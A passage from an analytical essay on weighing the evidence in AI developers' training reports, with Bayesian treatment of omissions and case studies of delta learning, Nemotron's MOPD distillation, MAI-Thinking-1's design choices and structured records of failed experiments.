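McAleese's description is good evidence that o1 doesn't run a separate tree search when it answers a question, but weaker evidence about how o1 was trained. A developer could use a process reward model to supply the rewards for RL, or use tree search to produce training examples, and still end up with a language model trained with RL. Chen's statement makes both a little less likely, because R1 succeeded without them, but he wrote about only some of the core ideas.

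OpenAI's original silence was weak evidence about o1's methods. If a reader thought there was a 50% chance that o1 used tree search, and a 5% chance that OpenAI would say so if it did, silence should have lowered the reader's estimate only to 49%. That estimate still rested on OpenAI's published research and the backgrounds of its staff, and the same kind of guess had been wrong for text-davinci-002. A company's published research is some evidence of what goes into its products, but the company may have changed the method before release or found a simpler one that worked.

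### When an omission is informative

An omission is most informative when the developer has regularly mentioned the method before. Suppose a developer has described the same method, with settings, in every report for two years. Developers tend to keep methods they know, so there might be an 80% chance that the next model uses it too. If the next report is just as detailed but doesn't mention the method, and m, the chance that the developer would mention the method if it had used it, is 95%, then the 80% falls to 17%. For a secretive developer with m at 20%, it would fall only to 76%.

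Readers can treat an omission as evidence that the developer has abandoned a method only if the rest of the report is as detailed as the developer's earlier ones. If the training section has shrunk from thirty pages to two, the developer has probably changed its publication policy, and readers can infer little from the missing method. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index found that fewer companies disclosed their training stages and objectives than in earlier editions.

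A secretive developer's repeated silence about a method is weaker evidence against its use than it looks. Brewer (2024), in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, points out that scientists who study the distant past use missing evidence even when they had little chance of finding any. Under McGrew's formula, silence is still slight evidence against use when the chance of a mention is only 20%, and several silences can add up. If each of five reports had an independent 20% chance of mentioning a method the developer used throughout, silence in all five would lower the probability of use from 50% to about 25%.

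But the reports of one company aren't independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the company has a rule against ever naming the method, and that without the rule each report would have a 40% chance of mentioning it. The chance of a mention in any one report is still 20%, but five reports that don't mention the method now lower the probability that the company uses it only to 35%, because the later reports add nothing to the first if the rule exists.

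The same omission in detailed reports from several developers is more useful, though mainly as evidence about the field as a whole. Suppose five developers each have an 80% chance of mentioning a method if they use it, and none mentions it. If all five used it, the chance of this would be about 1 in 3,000, so the method almost certainly isn't universal. But if each developer independently had a 50% chance of using it before the reports were considered, each still has a 17% chance afterward, and there is a 60% chance that at least one uses it.

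Inferring that a developer did not use a method because its report does not mention it works best for whole training stages, which developers expect to name. Developers may all leave out a routine step, such as removing duplicate examples, because they assume everyone does it, so a method could be missing from every report because every developer uses it.

DPO's absence from the 2026 recipes is evidence that a separate DPO stage is no longer standard among developers that publish their recipes. It is much weaker evidence about the largest closed companies, which publish little about their training. Lambert suggested in the Interconnects conversation that these companies may use preference methods without saying so, and their public reports would look the same either way.

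## How should a reader weigh a particular report?

When a developer does write about a method, the weight of its claim depends mostly on what it publishes besides the method's name. The evidence falls into six levels, from weakest to strongest:

| What the developer publishes | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The method's name | The method was part of a recipe good enough to release | Whether the developer chose it for quality, cost or habit |
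| A reason | Which of these motives mattered, according to the developer | Whether anyone tested the reason |
| An ablation | The part made a difference in this recipe | Whether a rival would have done as well |
| A matched comparison with a tuned rival | The method beat a named alternative at equal cost | Whether it would do so with another model or other data |
| The same result at several scales | The advantage lasts as models or training runs grow | Whether it depends on one team's code, data and tests |
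| Repetition by an independent group | One team's mistakes or interests don't explain the result | How far it extends to other tasks |

These levels apply to single claims. A developer may publish a careful comparison for one choice and a single sentence about the next.

When a report describes abandoning a method, a description of the failed setup detailed enough for others to rerun counts as an additional level of evidence, between an ablation and a matched comparison. A released model shows that its developer got the adopted method to work at least once, but a failed run usually leaves outsiders nothing to examine, so they can rule out faulty code or poor settings only by repeating it.

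Stronger evidence often replaces weaker evidence instead of adding to it. In the earlier example, 20% of new methods were better than the incumbent, and a report of adoption raised the probability that a particular method was better to 50%. Suppose the developer then publishes the matched comparison behind its decision, and such comparisons favour 80% of the better methods and 10% of the others. The likelihood ratio is 8, which raises the probability from the original 20% to 67%. A reader shouldn't count the adoption as well, because the developer based it on that comparison.

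If a second group runs an independent test of the same quality and gets the same result, the probability rises to 94%. But the second group may use the same model and test questions. If its test repeats half of the first test's false positives, the probability rises only to 76%.

Even a repeated result may not carry over to another recipe. Lambert said in the Interconnects conversation that companies and non-profits ask him for post-training advice, and that he doesn't know how to give it without spending 20 hours a week on the details of their recipes.

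### Delta learning and Olmo 3

Olmo 3's developers built its preference pairs with delta learning, a method that Scott Geng and colleagues described in 2025. The developer counts a larger model's answer as better than a smaller model's without checking either one. The student can train on these pairs with DPO even if it is already stronger than both models that wrote them.

The DPO objective helps to explain why this can work. For each pair, training minimises

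−log σ(β[log(π(better) / π₀(better)) − log(π(worse) / π₀(worse))]),

where π is the student's current probability for an answer, π₀ is its probability before DPO, β is a setting, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The student lowers this quantity by making the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. Nothing in the formula requires the better answer to be good. If the larger model makes fewer arithmetic slips than the smaller one, the pairs can teach the student to avoid slips, although both models make more of them than it does. SFT has no worse answer to compare with, so it pulls the student towards the weak model's own level.

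The study tested this on GSM8K, the set of school-level mathematics problems:

| Student model | GSM8K score |
|---|---|
| Before further training | 76.0% |
| After imitating the weak data | 70.3% |
| After DPO on the weak pairs | 81.5% |

This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after score, because the study also tested a second method that used the weak data and made the student worse. GSM8K has about 1,300 test questions, so luck in answering them is unlikely to explain a gain of 5.5 points. The study also trained 8-billion-parameter models on answers from models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. The trained models matched Tülu 3's average score on 11 benchmarks, although Tülu 3's developers had used much stronger models, such as GPT-4o, to build its preference data. Tülu 3 was a fair comparison because its own developers had tuned it.

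The Allen Institute scaled the method up for Olmo 3, pairing answers from Qwen3 models with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. Its developers reported, as the study had, that more SFT on the larger model's answers hurt the student, while DPO on the pairs improved it. This extends the result to reasoning models and stronger data, but it isn't an independent replication, because Allen Institute researchers had also worked on the original study.

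It also doesn't show how much the gain depends on Qwen, which matters if, as Lambert suspects, DPO repairs flaws left by imitating Qwen's answers. Preference pairs from an unrelated family of models would help to test this dependence.

Olmo 3's developers found that the better of two SFT checkpoints was not the better starting point for DPO. Suppose, with invented numbers, that checkpoint A scores 70 after SFT and 72 after DPO, while checkpoint B scores 68 and then 74. A team that keeps the higher-scoring checkpoint after each stage would choose A and finish two points lower. The measured gain from DPO would also depend on the checkpoint, at two points for A and six for B. An ablation of one stage is therefore more convincing if the developer also reports results after the final stage of training.

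### MOPD in Nemotron 3 Ultra

NVIDIA gives much more detail than most developers about MOPD, in which specialist teachers score a student's own answers. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) compares the student after mixed RL, the student after two rounds of MOPD, and the teacher for each domain. It defines the share of the teacher's gain that the student recovered as

recovery = (score after MOPD − score before) / (teacher's score − score before).

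The student's scores rose on all 11 benchmarks in the comparison, but recovery varied enormously. Seven of them show the range:

| Benchmark | Before MOPD | After MOPD | Teacher | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 173% |
| Multi-Challenge (long conversations) | 60.3 | 63.8 | 63.3 | 117% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 88% |
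| GDPval (office work) | 28.9 | 46.7 | 49.5 | 86% |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 67% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming problems) | 87.4 | 89.0 | 92.4 | 32% |
| HLE (hard academic questions) | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 17% |

The recovery percentages are less reliable when the teacher was only slightly ahead of the student. On Multi-Challenge the gap was three points, so a one-point change in the student's final score would change recovery by 33 percentage points. NVIDIA treats differences of up to one point as noise in its tests of the reasoning teacher, and by that standard the HLE gain of 1.1 points is barely above noise. The SWE-Bench and BrowseComp results are more reliable because both the gap and the student's improvement were large.

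To explain its trouble with teachers trained differently from the student, NVIDIA suggests that a teacher gives useful feedback only on text resembling what it learned to write. If the two models learned different habits during SFT, the student writes passages that the teacher would rarely produce, and the teacher's probabilities become a poor guide. NVIDIA therefore added a warmup, a light round of SFT on data from the teachers' training, before starting MOPD. It tested the warmup on three benchmarks:

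| Benchmark | Before | MOPD without warmup | MOPD with warmup | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 28.9 | 35.3 | 46.7 | 49.5 |
| BrowseComp | 31.0 | 33.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| HLE | 25.6 | 26.3 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

The student recovered 31% of the teacher's gain on GDPval and 10% on BrowseComp without the warmup, and 86% and 67% with it. Most of the improvement on these two tests therefore depended on the warmup, which was ordinary SFT. There is no score for a student that had the warmup but not MOPD. If the warmup alone brought GDPval to 45, MOPD would have added less than two points, but if it brought GDPval only to 32, the combination would matter far more than either part.

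The warmup made almost no difference on HLE. NVIDIA believes this is because the reasoning teacher had been trained on about 40 billion tokens of extra SFT data that the student had never seen, much of it generated by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. MOPD can only score what the student writes, so it offers little help with lines of reasoning that the student rarely produces. Ordinary distillation, which is SFT on the teachers' answers, would train the student on those lines of reasoning directly, so HLE is a natural place to look for its advantage over MOPD.

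A matched comparison would need these runs, all starting from the same student after mixed RL and using the same teachers:

1. MOPD with the warmup, as NVIDIA ran it.
2. The warmup alone.
3. Ordinary distillation, with the same total computing as MOPD and its own search for good settings.

The totals would have to include the computing that the student uses to write answers for MOPD and that the teachers use to write answers for SFT. NVIDIA acknowledges part of the gap, saying that it lacked the time and resources to systematically evaluate the alternative of using specialists to generate SFT data before RL or MOPD. Without this disclosure, a reader might suspect that NVIDIA ran the comparison and left out an unfavourable result.

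NVIDIA's evidence supports the claim that MOPD with a warmup improved this student, but it doesn't establish that MOPD was the best way to do so. Xie and colleagues' experiment is a closer test of that question. They found that SFT on specialists' answers was about as accurate as MOPD, although their models were far smaller than Nemotron 3 Ultra.

NVIDIA used MOPD again for a later model. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Super went through two MOPD stages with four specialists, while Lightning had none. Repeated use suggests that NVIDIA was satisfied with the method, but this is still adoption by the same company with the same software. Leaving MOPD out of Lightning doesn't show that it would have failed there.

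### A variant that NVIDIA dropped

NVIDIA also reported variants of MOPD that it dropped. In preliminary experiments, it trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities for the top few tokens or the whole vocabulary, instead of using only the token the student wrote. This didn't improve MOPD and did consistently worse on some agentic benchmarks, including Terminal Bench. NVIDIA suspects that matching every probability amplifies errors on passages unfamiliar to the teacher. It warns readers not to conclude that the dropped variants are "fundamentally ineffective".

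*OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) gives that warning some support. It describes a 0.8-billion-parameter model for reading documents, trained with several 4-billion-parameter teachers. The developers compared the same two approaches and got the opposite result. Matching several likely tokens worked better overall, particularly for extracting text and document structure. They suggest that a very small student benefits from seeing how the teacher ranks the alternatives.

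DeepSeek also preferred full probabilities, while Ma and colleagues found a slight advantage for the single token. These disagreements may come from the size of the student, the task, or how much the teachers' training differed from the student's. NVIDIA says which option worked better and gives a plausible reason, but it reports no scores or settings, so readers can't tell which of these factors explains the disagreements.

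### What Microsoft tested for MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft AI chose a simpler way to combine specialists, SFT followed by a short RL stage. It requires every decision to be testable, but the published evidence is far stronger for the base model than for post-training.

For the base model, Microsoft trains a series of models of increasing size, which it calls a ladder. It fits a curve to the ordinary design's results,

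L = A·C^(−α) + E,

where L is the prediction error on test data, C is the cost of training, E is the error that no amount of training removes, and A and α set the height and steepness of the curve. If a new design reaches error L′ at cost C′, Microsoft uses the curve to find what the ordinary design would have cost at the same error, and divides that by C′. A result of 1.3 means that the ordinary design would have needed 30% more.

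Microsoft used this measure to choose how many experts each specialised layer should contain. Compared with 256 experts, the gain was about 1.19 for 512 and 1.35 for 1,024. Microsoft chose 512 to balance quality against the efficiency of training and running the model. A reader who knew only the final design could easily conclude that 1,024 experts did worse.

The published comparison of layer layouts covers several scales, from 0.4 to 2.6 billion active parameters. The released model has about 35 billion, so Microsoft still had to assume that the trend would continue.

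Microsoft's report mostly states its post-training findings without showing the results behind them. Several concern self-distillation, which Microsoft used to restart RL after a run collapsed or a better base model became available. It collected answers written during RL, trained a fresh checkpoint to imitate them, and continued RL from there. The developers describe "extensive ablations" of this procedure but list the conclusions without scores.

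| What Microsoft chose | What it rejected | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic adjustment of the limit on probability increases | An entropy bonus | A statement that the bonus did worse, and a plot of entropy staying near its target |
| 16-bit arithmetic for training and generating answers | Lower precision | A statement that 16-bit training was more stable |
| Answers from several late checkpoints | Answers from the final checkpoint only | A statement that the final checkpoint's answers led to weaker results once RL resumed |
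| Correct answers only | Correct and incorrect answers together | A statement that both performed similarly |
| A random selection of answers | The shortest answers, or a selection by other rules | A statement that random selection did better |

These statements are more informative than the names of the methods alone, because they report private tests, identify the option that did worse, and sometimes give a reason. But a reader can't tell whether an option lost by half a point or by ten. The entropy plot shows that the adjustment controls entropy, but not that it produces a better model.

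Microsoft's rejection of the entropy bonus has some outside support, because Mistral also preferred to adjust the limit. The two choices aren't fully independent, since Microsoft cites Mistral's work on the subject, but Microsoft also reports its own test result.

The choice of SFT to combine the three specialists has weaker support. Microsoft tried different data mixtures and settled on one in which science, mathematics and coding made up 56% of the examples and 89% of the tokens. Its account of this stage doesn't compare SFT with MOPD. It also doesn't compare the specialists' scores with the combined model's, so readers can't calculate a recovery rate like NVIDIA's. MAI-Thinking-1 shows that a developer can build a competitive model without MOPD, but MOPD might still have improved it.

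### Questions to ask of any report

- Does the developer claim that the method beats doing nothing, a named rival, or a named rival at equal cost?
- Who ran the rival, and how many settings did they try for it?
- Does the cost include the teachers, the generated answers and the discarded runs?
- What else changed at the same time?
- How many versions did the developer choose from, and did it test the winner on new questions?
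- At what model size and on which tasks did the result hold, and has anyone outside the company repeated it?

For an abandoned method, the most useful extra question is what change might have rescued it.

### The smallest useful record of a failure

A developer could answer most of that question in six lines, without writing a paper. NVIDIA's brief account of matching the teacher's full probabilities shows which lines tend to be missing:

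| Field | Why others need it | NVIDIA's account |
|---|---|---|
| Method | To know exactly what failed | Matching the teacher's probabilities for the top tokens or the whole vocabulary |
| Model size | Some methods fail only on small models | Not stated for these experiments |
| Budget | A short run may miss a late improvement | "Preliminary experiments", with no amount of computing |
| Tuning range | One bad setting can look like a bad method | Not stated |
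| Result | To judge how large the failure was | No improvement, and worse on some agentic tests, without scores |
| Suspected cause | To know what to change next | Unreliable feedback on passages unfamiliar to the teacher |

The developer could add the three missing details in a minute, since its records should already contain them. Competitors would learn little from them about its successful recipe.

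Wang (2026), in *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*, proposes a more formal record for AI agents that carry out research. Each record describes the attempted route, the observation, the failure, the reason for it and a recommended alternative. The writer must also classify the failure by choosing from fixed lists:

- Layer: whether the fault lay in the implementation, the communication or the method. For scientific failures, the hypothesis and the measurement are further options.
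- Scope: whether the failure is local, limited to certain conditions, or general.
- Degree: whether the result contradicted the idea or was, for example, partial, inconclusive or unstable.
- Action: whether to retry, change the method, narrow the claim or abandon the route.
- Risk: how far ignoring the failure could mislead later work.

The fixed lists would improve on much of what developers publish now, because a developer that had to choose between "inconclusive" and "contradicted" couldn't simply write that a method didn't work. Wang also has a separate agent write the record from the code and output, so that the agent that failed doesn't describe its own attempt too generously.

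But the schema has no named field for model size, budget or tuning range. A writer could mention them under the attempted route, but could also omit all three and still call the failure general. For DeepSeek's early RL runs, stating the model sizes, 7 and 16 billion parameters, would have let readers see that larger models remained untested.

Wang's evidence that such records help is promising but limited. On 38 scientific programming tasks, agents solved 12 at the first attempt and 12 when they simply tried again. With one record of the earlier failure, they solved 14. Agents that saw the raw code and output of their failures over three rounds solved 17. Those given a single record summarising three failed rounds solved 18, only one more, and used about 101,000 tokens per task compared with 56,000.

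A record of failed attempts can still help. In one task, an agent tried three versions of a neural network, and each ran out of time. The record listed slow computation as their common fault and included a recommendation to use a simple linear regression, which passed. Such a fault appears within minutes on a small programming task, but finding the common cause of three failures in post-training could take three expensive runs. The record should therefore include the budget and the range of settings from the start.
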